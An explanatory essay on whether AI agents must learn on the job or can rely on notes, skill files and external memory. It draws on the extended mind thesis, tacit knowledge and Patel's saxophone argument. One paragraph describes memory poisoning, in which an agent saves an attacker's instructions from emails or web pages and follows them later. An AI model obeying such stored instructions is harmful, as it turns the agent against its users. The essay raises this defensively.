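# People rely on documents, checklists and institutions: does AI then need to learn on the job?

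## The argument and the terms it uses

A new claims handler at an insurance company reads the handbook in the first week and asks a colleague when it has no answer. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, can work from the same handbook but rereads it at the start of every session. After six months, the employee hardly opens the handbook, while the agent would still handle a claim no better without it than on its first day. If both settle claims correctly, this difference may not matter.

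Whether AI needs to learn on the job has become central to the dispute over how soon it could transform the economy. AI companies normally stop changing a model's internals once they release it, so the model does not learn from its work as an employee does. Some researchers and commentators see this as the main obstacle to AI that can take over whole jobs. Others reply that people also rely on notes, manuals, checklists and their firms' accumulated knowledge, and that an AI system with good enough documents could manage without this kind of learning.

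### Weights, context and memory

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that change during training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, describes them as the strengths of the connections between a network's units, which start out random and which training adjusts until the network responds usefully to its input. Anything a model can do without documents, such as write German or explain what an insurance excess is, comes from its weights. A frozen model's weights do not change while people use it, even if a user tells it that it did well. Developers freeze the weights because further training on new material tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old material in with the new reduces the damage but takes more time and computing.

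The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. For the claims agent, it holds the handbook, the customer's letter and whatever the agent has written so far. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts 128,000 tokens at about a 300-page book, and by early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens. A handbook fits easily, but a record of someone's working life may not. Epoch AI, in *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, estimated that a million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, though about 40 million might cover several months if text and audio are enough.

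In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using information in its context window, without any change to its weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, gave an example from writing essays with a model. The model's first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote one and showed it his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended.

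External memory means records kept outside a person's head, or outside a model's weights, for later use. A diary is external memory for a person, and a folder of notes or a searchable database can be external memory for a model. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last month, its software has saved some facts in a database and can load them into the context window.

That software belongs to the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions. In *Externalization in LLM Agents* (LLM stands for large language model), Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to add a feature to a large body of code. The harness supplies notes about the project, runs the steps in order and checks the results. It also provides skill files, which contain instructions and sometimes scripts, for the agent to open as needed. None of this changes the model's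 weights. Notes and skill files are therefore workarounds that bring new knowledge or procedures to a frozen model from outside its weights.

When a long job is about to fill the context window, the harness may replace the working record with a summary so that the model can continue. Engineers call this compaction, and it loses some of the detail in the record. Patel found that a coding agent would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

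Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use. Many people use the term only for improvement through changes to the weights, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next paradigm* (June 2026) does. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses it for growing competence as the world changes, whether the update goes into the prompt, an external memory or the weights. If the claims agent adds a line to its notes after a mistake and avoids the mistake the next week, that counts as continual learning only under the broader definition. So some people who call continual learning unnecessary may be expecting the same machines as some who call it essential.

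Freezing a model's weights is current practice, but such models don't require it, and the line between frozen and learning models is not perfectly sharp. Developers can add a small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen model, which works for modest adjustments but not for large new skills. NVIDIA has presented a research method in which a model compresses text into its weights as it reads.

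### The premises and the two conclusions

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. Competent human work rests largely on external memory, procedures and institutions.
2. AI systems can use these too.
3. What matters is the performance of the whole system, wherever its knowledge sits.
4. So an AI system does not have to learn its job into its weights.

There is now little doubt that AI systems can use such aids. To explain why the aids help, Zhou and colleagues draw on the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who held that a good aid changes the task more than it increases the person's abilities. A shopping list replaces the hard problem of recalling the items with the easy one of recognising them on paper, without improving the shopper's memory. A store of notes does something similar for a model, and a skill file spares it from working out a procedure again each time, with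 slightly different results. Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes around the model rather than in it.

The review by Zhou and colleagues, though, defends a thesis that is weaker than the argument's conclusion. They expect weights and outside aids to cover a task together, which leaves open how little the weights can contribute and whether they can stay frozen permanently.

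The inference from people to AI is the weaker part of the argument. Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, points out in a short commentary, *What is agent memory?*, that people never stop learning. Whatever in the brain corresponds to a model's weights changes all the time, and people use sticky notes and textbooks in addition. So when a handbook serves an employee well, the success depends on both the handbook and a brain that learns a little from each use of it. Apart from people with certain kinds of amnesia, hardly anyone works from documents alone. To extend the argument from ordinary workers to a model with frozen weights, a defender has to show that this constant learning adds little to the work, or that AI systems have a substitute for it, such as much wider knowledge from training or much more text in view at once.

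How much the defender must show depends on which conclusion they are defending. The strong conclusion is that no job requires AI to learn by updating its weights. A single kind of work that documents and in-context learning cannot support would refute it. The weak conclusion is that such learning is not required for most economic work, or for AI that transforms the economy. This version tolerates exceptions, but it depends on how much paid work falls among them, which is much harder to measure. One half of the weak conclusion could also be true without the other, since AI that took over a few large sectors might transform the economy while people kept most occupations.

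An experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* bears on both versions. A team from the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere put a small open model, Qwen3-8B, through a series of tasks and compared eight ways of carrying lessons from one stage to the next. Two of the methods revise a written prompt or playbook and leave the model's weights unchanged. While the model practised on financial questions, the revised prompt brought a gain of almost 40%, but nearly all of it was gone after the next stage, on biology. The team concluded that such methods are insufficient by themselves in most of the settings it tried.

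The same paper also reports a result more favorable to the strong conclusion. On three-step chains of linked actions in an email program, a larger model completed 46.5% with a playbook and 32.4% without one, with no change to its weights. The loss on financial questions is limited evidence against the strong conclusion, for two reasons. The test used an eight-billion-parameter model that does not reason before it answers and is far behind current systems. It also put the lessons on finance and biology in one prompt, whereas a company would keep them in separate folders.

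### Notes in place of learning: *Prosaic Continual Learning*

The fullest written statement of the case is *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026 on the online forum LessWrong. Its author supposes that nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights from its work, partly because a day's or even a month's work provides very little training data. The title calls the proposed substitute "prosaic" because it needs no theoretical breakthrough.

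The proposed substitute for learning on the job is a note-taking routine. While a model does a task, it holds everything it comes across, perhaps a dozen novels' worth of text, in its context window. When it finishes, it writes some short memories that stay in its context in every later session, such as the company's preference for German or which folder holds the documentation. It also writes long documentation of what it did and learned, which stays on disk until a later session needs it. The author already uses a similar system in software projects, where every new agent receives a concise file that points to a larger set of documents.

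Note-taking by models has so far worked only moderately well, and the author's explanation is that good notes are hard to write. A model has to distinguish the information in its weights from what it picked up in the session, then predict how a fresh copy will interpret a terse line. Early chatbots saved irrelevant facts and brought them up in the wrong context. If this explanation is right, memory should improve as models do, and there is some sign that it does. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept only 10, containing plans and tested rules, and got much further.

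But better notes do not help if they never reach the model. Lorica also reports on an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle. The framework picked six entries from memory before it received each task, and the right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. The fault was in the harness, so a better note-writer would not have fixed it.

The essay then proposes training the skill itself. After a task, the model would write notes, and new copies would use them to attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would combine all the scores and subtract a small penalty for length. Including unrelated tasks is meant to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The author had run no experiment and calls this "a sketch, not a tested proposal".

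Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) has since tested part of the argument. Engram, a company that works on memory for AI models, gave models a fixed set of good notes and trained the models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across its benchmarks, and the gains persisted when the notes changed. The experiment tested only how models read notes, not how they write them. The result partly supports the argument, since the knowledge was in the notes, and partly counts against it, since the models learned the skill of using notes in their weights.

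The author of *Prosaic Continual Learning* would probably not mind. The notes are there to carry information, and greater intelligence is supposed to come with the next model, which inherits the old notes and condenses them; by the essay's rough token arithmetic, the memories can pile up for weeks before space runs out. A comparison with the brain explains why the author thinks this could be enough:

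| In people | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| Working memory, which holds about ten items | Context window, which is far larger |
| A buffer in the hippocampus (a part of the brain that stores new memories quickly), lasting hours to weeks | Documentation on disk; the author calls the parallel weak |
| Long-term memory, which changes over days | No counterpart while the weights are frozen |
| Evolution, which raises intelligence over many generations | Training of the next model, within months |

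AI systems lack long-term memory, and the author suspects that they can do without it. People have to move knowledge into long-term memory because their working memory holds so little at once. If working memory were too large to fill in a lifetime, they might not need to.

One reader objected that experts differ from novices because their knowledge has become part of how they think, which no quantity of notes can achieve. The author replied that a person reads perhaps ten words a second and a model on the order of 100,000, so for a model, reading a note is closer to remembering than to looking something up. This is a fair reply about access to knowledge, although someone in another comment exchange worried that models attend unevenly to the text they are given. But the reply does not address how long-term memory also turns repeated experience into skill. The comparison with the brain helps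 the argument less here than it seems to. The author claims that adults do not become more intelligent, but grants in a footnote that their knowledge and skills keep growing. That growth is most of what an employer gains from a worker's first year.

In the comments, the author says that weight-based learning will probably arrive anyway. The author claims only that most of its benefits can be had before then, so the essay supports the weak conclusion.

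### Who accepts the argument, and what it has to cover

The researcher Nathan Lambert and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accept at least the weak conclusion, according to Transformer. Those who reject the argument include Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, Jessy Lin of Engram in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, and Steven Byrnes in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Patel also rejects it, and in 2025 he compared the workarounds to teaching the saxophone by passing written notes from one failed pupil to the next. Forecasts depend on the answer. If documents suffice, the remaining work is largely to improve notes and lengthen context windows. If they do not, AI that can hold down a job requires a method nobody has yet. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that either models will soon learn on the job or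 artificial general intelligence is not imminent.

Patel has since moved to a position between the two camps. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and cannot do his video editor's job. But he now expects AI to automate AI research and thereby develop the missing abilities, which is why *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) forecasts superintelligence by 2030. On this view, the economy can still change soon even if the argument from human practice fails.

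The premise about human work covers several things that people do with documents and institutions, and the comparison with AI may hold for some and fail for others. People store knowledge outside their heads. They write down what they have learned from experience, as far as they can put it into words. They follow procedures, such as a pilot's checklist, and turn instructions into skill through practice. They grasp new concepts, sometimes from books. Firms keep knowledge after the workers who had it leave, some of it in files and some in routines, which are regular ways of working that belong to the organisation rather than to any one member. The strong conclusion requires a frozen model to have an adequate substitute for every one of these functions, while the weak one requires it only for those on which most paid work, or an economic transformation, depends.

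## Whether a notebook can count as memory: the extended mind

People and AI seem easiest to compare in how they store knowledge outside the head. Long before language models existed, philosophers argued that a notebook can literally be part of its owner's memory. If they are right, a notes file could be an AI agent's memory, and the complaint that the agent's weights never change would be much weaker.

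### Inga, Otto and the parity principle

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses two imaginary visitors to the Museum of Modern Art in New York to argue that a notebook can count as memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in it and walks there too.

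Inga presumably believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the entry explains his behaviour just as her memory explains hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, though nothing inside his head would have been different.

The example rests on the parity principle. According to Clark and Chalmers, a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would, without hesitation, call it that had it happened inside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the mind takes about a second. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press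 the button to find out whether a shape fits, so they do some of their thinking by pressing it.

The principle rules out rejecting Otto's notebook merely because it is outside his skin, but it does not settle which outside objects qualify. Clark and Chalmers addressed that question by listing four features of Otto's case. When the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can get at its contents easily and trusts them automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there. They were unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

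### An agent's notes file under the four conditions

Suppose the insurance company's claims agent has a short file of memories, which the harness loads in every session, and a large folder, which the agent searches when it needs to.

| Condition | Short file | Searchable folder |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Met | Often not met |
| Easy access | Met | Depends on the search |
| Automatic trust | Mostly met | Mostly met, with a security risk |
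| Past endorsement | Met for the agent's own notes | Met for its own notes, but not for the company's handbook |

The short file is at least as available as Otto's notebook, which he cannot read in the dark. The folder is a weaker case because it may not be used constantly. A stored rule may never reach the model, as in the agent framework that Lorica described. Clark and Chalmers held that a file is less clearly part of someone's beliefs if that person often acts without consulting it.

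A system can fail to find information that it has stored. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot called Digital Andy to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly 980,000 words, into pieces. For each question, a program fetched the pieces closest to it in meaning and passed them to an OpenAI model, whose weights stayed the same. The chatbot could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the pieces were paragraphs but not when they were whole sections, because the search then missed the passage that mentioned Lolo.

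Automatic trust seems harmless in Otto's case because only he writes in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers asked whether he would believe an entry that someone else had slipped in, and left the question open. AI agents face this problem in practice, because an agent that saves text from emails and web pages may also save an attacker's instructions and follow them in later sessions. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) cites an attack of this kind with a success rate of 98.2%. A careful developer would therefore make the agent check its notes, so the agent would trust them less automatically than Otto trusts his.

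An agent's own notes meet the fourth condition, past endorsement, at least if an earlier session with the same weights counts as the same agent. The company's handbook does not, although handbooks are among the main examples in the argument from human practice. Dropping the condition would allow the handbook to count, but it would also strengthen the common objection that the extended mind includes far too much. Clark and Chalmers replied that the internet would probably not qualify unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. An AI agent with a search tool can fit that description. Without the fourth condition, it might "believe" a vast number of web pages that it has never opened.

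The argument about the economy does not depend on whether philosophers count a notebook as memory. An agent can handle a claim correctly by consulting the handbook, even if it did not believe the handbook's contents beforehand.

Otto also decides when to open his notebook, whereas a separate program searched Digital Andy's store and passed the results to the model. Smart and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was not an extended system, though they note in a footnote that the three of them disagree about how much this matters. In newer agents, the model itself decides when to search, so the objection does not apply to them.

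Their tests also show how easy it is to credit a store with knowledge that is already in the model's weights. Without the store and with standard instructions, the model answered the question "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. When they told it to answer as Andy Clark, still without the store, that cue was enough for it to identify Otto correctly. Anyone measuring what a set of notes adds therefore has to check what the model can do with a better prompt alone.

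### Objections from Adams, Aizawa and Rupert

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that something can be connected to a mind without being part of it. A kidney depends constantly on the heart, but the heart is not part of the kidney. They also held that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while ink on paper means something only because readers have agreed on what the marks stand for.

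Defenders of the extended mind reply that they never meant the connection to be enough by itself. It lets the notebook entry do the job of a belief, and they think anything that does that job is a belief. Clark also doubts that everything in the head has meaning of its own. For example, a Venn diagram pictured in the mind still depends on convention for its meaning.

This dispute is about what belongs to a mind, while the argument about AI depends only on the premise that the whole system's performance is what matters. If Adams and Aizawa are right, an agent's files are tools outside its mind, but the agent can still use them to do its job.

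An objection from the philosopher Robert Rupert has more bearing on AI because it concerns how memory works. When people learn a list of word pairs and then a second list that matches the same first words with new second words, their memory of the old pairs tends to interfere with the new ones. People also tend to remember a pair better when they think of their own link between the two words. A notebook shows neither effect, so Rupert argued that human memory and written records are too different for a science of memory to treat them as one kind of thing.

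Clark replies that such effects are peculiarities of human biology, and that a Martian whose memory recorded facts without interference would still remember them. Popple (2026) disagrees in *The Write Kind of Memory*. Popple accepts that a thing's role matters more than its location, but argues that Otto's notebook and human memory have different roles, because human memory reconstructs the past and helps to regulate what a person believes, and the notebook does neither.

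Clark's reply seems good enough for the question of where Otto's belief about the museum is, but the peculiarities of human memory matter more for learning. Old word pairs probably interfere with new ones because the brain stores both partly in the same connections, and this overlap also seems to help people apply a lesson to new cases. Artificial neural networks can also apply what they learn to new cases, and they also suffer from interference, of which catastrophic forgetting is an extreme form. Adding an entry to Otto's notebook leaves the old entries intact but doesn't improve them.

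### Aids that work differently from brains

John Sutton and Richard Menary, two later philosophers in this tradition, think external aids matter largely because they work differently from the brain, and they put less weight on the likeness between the two. Paper keeps words and figures exactly as written, while the brain blends and revises what it stores. In long multiplication, the paper holds the intermediate results, so the person does only small sums. Menary stresses that people must first learn to use written notations, and that this learning changes what they can do.

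Clark and Chalmers had already made a similar point about schoolchildren and trainees. As these learners get used to their tools, the brain "learns to play its role" in the combined system. This account fits an experienced employee with a handbook better than the story of Otto does, but it also supports Downes's objection that people keep learning while they use such aids.

A frozen model learns to work with documents and tools in general during training, before release. After release, it cannot adapt to a particular company's documents, but the company can rewrite them to suit the model.

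A well-chosen format can make a task much easier. In *The Power of Representation*, Norman describes a game in which two players take turns choosing digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. People find the game hard to follow, but if the digits are arranged in a magic square, it becomes noughts and crosses, which children play easily. For a conventional computer program, however, the version with sums is easier.

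Norman also describes a list of six medicines that a hospital gave to an 81-year-old man after a mild stroke. The list was organized by medicine, which suited the doctor, but the patient needed to know what to take at lunchtime. The psychologist Ruth Day turned it into a grid of medicines and times of day, and in her experiments people read the grid more accurately. Even a complete staff handbook may likewise need a different layout before it is much use to an AI agent.

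### Two views of a shopping list

In a 1991 essay, Norman distinguished two ways of looking at a shopping list. From the outside, the person and the list together remember more than the person could alone. For the shopper, the list replaces one task with others. Somebody has to write it, and the shopper has to remember to look at it and then read and interpret it.

The second view conflicts with the idea of the extended mind. *Cognitive Artifacts*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts Clark's view that such aids are real extensions of the mind with the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's view that a shopping list draws on different skills and leaves memory unchanged. Zhou and colleagues apply Norman's ideas to AI agents but do not commit to the stronger claims about extended minds.

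The argument's third premise is that only the whole system's performance matters. This means judging the system from the outside, which is reasonable for a single piece of work. A customer with a burst pipe does not mind whether the claims handler remembered the rule on water damage or looked it up.

But an employer buys work over months and years, and two systems that do equally well today may not do so later. A new kind of fraud may appear that the handbook does not cover. The agent may not realise that a page is relevant, or may misread it. These failures correspond to the tasks Norman's shopper still has: writing the list, remembering to look at it and interpreting it. An employee faces the same tasks but usually gets better at them with practice. A system built on a frozen model gets better at them only if someone improves its notes or harness, or replaces the model.

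The third premise is still defensible if "performance" covers how the system does over time, including how fast it improves and what it costs to run. But then the premise no longer leads directly to the conclusion that AI doesn't need to learn its job by changing its weights, because the dispute is about whether a frozen model with good notes can keep up with a worker who learns.

### Memo and memory

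Xu and colleagues base their definition of memory on the difference between a better-equipped system and a better model. They write a model's behaviour as P(X | θ, C), the probability of an output X given the model's weights θ and the text C in its context window. Developers can change it by changing either θ or C. They call a record that an agent adds to an external store a "memo", and reserve "internalized memory" for a lasting change in the weights or another trained part of the system.

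An agent that has only memos has the same weights after any number of sessions as it had at the start (θₜ = θ₀). It may do far better with its notes than it did in its first session, but without them it is no more competent than it was then. Xu and colleagues compare it to someone who writes a lesson in a diary and benefits only when something prompts them to look there, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere.

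This definition is clear, but it does not show that memos are inadequate. Clark and Chalmers already accepted that the combined system does worse without its outside part, just as a person does worse after losing part of the brain. Nobody judges Inga's memory by how well she would do without her hippocampus. A company can also back up an agent's files to guard against losing them.

A more serious problem, as with a diary, is that nothing may prompt the agent to open the note. Suppose the claims agent learns from a storm damage claim that a certain builder inflates invoices, and files the lesson under storms. When the same builder sends an invoice for a kitchen fire, a search for fire claims may miss the note. A line in the short file would avoid the problem, since the model has that file in view in every session. How much the distinction between memo and memory matters in practice therefore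 depends partly on how much an agent can keep in view and still use well.

The paper's argument is more qualified than its title. Xu and colleagues accept that a frozen model can work out a rule from examples in its context window and apply it to new cases. Their theorem on what retrieval cannot do efficiently covers only tasks where this ability falls short. They prefer external storage for facts that change or concern one user, because people can inspect and delete what is stored there. They also say that a system that learns from experience which notes to fetch has a form of lasting learning, even if its language model is frozen.

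Xu and colleagues have not tested their position on leading models with equal computing resources, but they propose a way to do so. Researchers would introduce agents to a field's concepts one at a time, then set problems that combine them. Some agents would stay frozen and use stored records or written rules, while others would also train on their experience. All would have the same resources. If the frozen agents consistently did as well as the others in a field, Xu and colleagues would give up their claim about performance in that field.

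### From stored beliefs to new abilities

The fact in Otto's notebook fits into one sentence and is useful to anyone who can read and find their way around Manhattan. Otto already has those abilities, and the thought experiment does not cover how he got them. Real patients who rely on notebooks can often still learn some skills through practice, so their brains are not frozen the way a model's weights are.

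The parallel is much weaker if Inga has learned an ability. Suppose she has spent a year learning to tell forged drawings from genuine ones. Otto could copy down everything her teachers said and still be unable to tell them apart. Applying the parity principle to learning supports the same conclusion. If someone knew all those lessons word for word but had to work out afresh what they meant for each drawing, she would remember the lessons, but few people would say she had learned the skill.

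Some abilities, though, can be stored outside an AI system's weights, as computer programs. Voyager, an agent that Xu and colleagues discuss, saves skills as code and retrieves them later. If the claims agent writes and tests a program that calculates payouts, it can run the program next time without working out the method again, which gives it much of the benefit a person gets from practice.

Clark and Chalmers's argument supports treating a belief the same way wherever it is stored, provided that it does the same job. It does not establish that every ability people gain from experience has an equivalent in notes or code. Whether an ability has one depends especially on how much of it people can write down.

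## How much of what people learn can be written down

Otto can look up only what he has written in his notebook, and the same limit applies to a company's handbook and an AI agent's notes. So the argument that AI need not learn on the job because people rely on documents depends on how much of their knowledge workers can write down. Philosophers and sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for what people show in their actions but cannot fully put into words.

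### Why people cannot say all they know

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi also used the example of cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, which brings the bicycle upright again, and so travels in a series of slight curves. According to Polanyi's rule, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

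In a 2010 book, the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, because people keep it secret, assume that everyone has it, or haven't noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body has learned, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is what people absorb from a community, such as how to cycle in a particular city's traffic, where drivers have their own habits of giving way. Taber, who reviewed the book, reports Collins's view that collective knowledge resides in society itself and that individuals feed on it like parasites.

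A better writer could write down most relational knowledge, if someone has noticed it and is willing to share it. Some somatic knowledge can be written down too. Polanyi wrote down the rule for cycling, which a human reader can't apply in time but an engineer could build into a machine. Somatic knowledge matters little for AI that does office work.

Collective knowledge is the hardest to write down. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, used the letter x in algebra as an example. It usually means the same thing in chalk or ink and on any day of the week, but a capital or italic X may mean something else, and x may stand for different numbers in two equations. Anyone who tries to list such rules ends up with something like a list of every past use of x, which Collins thought would not show people how to use x in future.

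Language models cast doubt on that last step. They were trained on an enormous number of uses of x, and they handle it correctly in equations that nobody has written before. So a system can learn a good deal of collective knowledge from text. But the models learned it in their weights, from public writing, which may contain nothing about the customs of one claims department.

### Building a laser from written sources

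*The TEA Set* is mainly about the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressures the electric discharge that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem in 1968 by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser's axis. It announced the device in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days.

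In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in universities, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Their written sources included a news item in *New Scientist*, a journal article from June 1970, preprints, internal reports and a steady flow of later papers. Several groups tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded. The laboratories that did get one working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced, four involved someone moving there for a long period. The teacher also had to have built the laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

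Visiting a laboratory with a working laser taught people details that the papers lacked. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the example of a large capacitor that feeds the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so people working from one naturally put this heavy object on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. The lead then had too much inductance, meaning it resisted rapid changes in current too strongly, and the laser would not work. Anyone who had seen a working laser in a laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

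Visits did not always help, because the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. Collins found that the source laboratory for one laser design gave other laboratories equations for the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One British laboratory could not machine them that exactly and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Two other laboratories built lasers that worked, even though one filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates and the other, in America, used lengths of aluminium banister rail. One of the developers had four theories of how such lasers operated that contradicted each other.

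Most of this could have been put into words. An author who knew that it mattered could have added "Keep the capacitor lead short" to the diagram. Some authors also held information back. A scientist at Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it too. In 1974 Collins reported that some builders thought the early articles more misleading than helpful, although in 2021 he remembered the journals as having very good information. The 1974 account is probably more reliable, and it makes the study a weaker test of what writing can do. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call.

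Still, visitors could copy things that even an honest article left out because neither they nor their hosts had noticed that those things mattered. Such gaps can last a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor (how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy), at least partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

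An AI agent that writes notes at the end of a session records what it believes mattered, as did the people who wrote up the laser. A complete log would contain more, but it would help only if it included the decisive detail. The length of an electrical lead, for example, would be missing unless someone had photographed the bench.

### Fogbank

Sometimes the people who do the work lack the missing knowledge too. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in American nuclear warheads. The United States stopped making it around 1990 and later dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of one type and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired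 or left.

Engineers reconstructed the process from the records that existed. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that the new Fogbank was purer than the original, which contained an impurity the warheads needed. The engineers could not have learned this from the records, because the original makers had never documented, tested or controlled the impurity and apparently did not know it mattered.

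This makes Fogbank an unusual example of lost know-how. The retired workers could have explained many steps, but they didn't know that the material needed a particular impurity. They might well have still made good Fogbank by repeating the old steps with the old materials. Once engineers had traced the failures to the missing impurity, they added it on purpose and monitored the amount. The written procedure needed only one more line, but finding out what to add took experiments rather than better writing. An AI system that could run such experiments could also write down the result, without any change to its weights.

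The cost of the episode is weaker evidence about lost knowledge than people often suppose. GAO reported a one-year delay and a $69 million overrun, but only $22 million of that went to solving the production problems. Another $23 million went to developing a substitute material, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant on standby. The auditors put much of the blame on management. The new plant had opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning the process.

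The agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In answers that appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the trouble to rebuilding a complex production line from scratch, but conceded that the loss of experienced staff made this harder.

### The saxophone argument

The best-known argument that notes cannot substitute for learning comes from Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagined teaching it through written instructions instead. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. When that student also fails, the teacher refines the instructions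 for the next one. Patel concluded that no child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, but that this is the only way users can teach a language model anything.

He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the models' work at five out of ten. Changing the models' instructions improved their work far less than his human editors had improved. The editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience liked.

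Patel also doubted that summaries could preserve the lessons. He cited the coding agent that often undid a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the summary omitted the reason for it. He expected summaries to do even worse outside software, where less of the work is text.

The coding example is weaker than the saxophone one because people can easily write down the reason for an optimisation. A programmer would put it in a comment next to the code, where it would be available in every later session. In Collins's terms, the missing knowledge was relational, and a better note would have preserved it.

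Patel's saxophone analogy is persuasive partly because playing the saxophone is a bodily skill, and partly because his students are beginners. A frozen model has already practised a great deal in training. For work close to what it practised, it is more like a professional musician, who can play an unfamiliar piece from sheet music and a few words from the bandleader. Those instructions are enough because they only have to cover what is particular to the piece. An agent can also make many attempts within one session and check each result. Patel's argument is much stronger for a job that requires an ability the model did not get from training, because the model is then a beginner too.

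Some office skills, like playing the saxophone, are hard to write down. A video editor feels that a clip drags, a negotiator senses that the other side is about to give way, and a claims handler finds a letter suspicious before knowing why. People learn this kind of judgement by working through many cases and getting feedback. An editor asked for a rule may say "cut earlier", which does not tell a novice how much earlier.

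Plenty of other knowledge is unwritten only because nobody took the trouble. Staff know who really approves a discount, or why the monthly report leaves out one subsidiary, and could explain it in a minute if asked. A reader commenting on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast described a designer who left a company, taking along more than 1,000 hours of conversations and undocumented insights, and whose replacement would need six to twelve months to become as productive. This is an anecdote, but people had already put much of that knowledge into words in those conversations. The obstacle was the labour of recording it and finding the relevant parts later, which software can now do cheaply if the staff allow it to listen.

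Some work falls between these cases because people cannot state a rule for it but can produce good examples. Patel never defined his style in his essay-writing sessions, yet the model's suggestions improved once it had seen a paragraph he had rewritten. He could have saved a dozen such paragraphs and shown them to the model at the start of each session. Saved examples can therefore serve as external memory, just as written instructions can.

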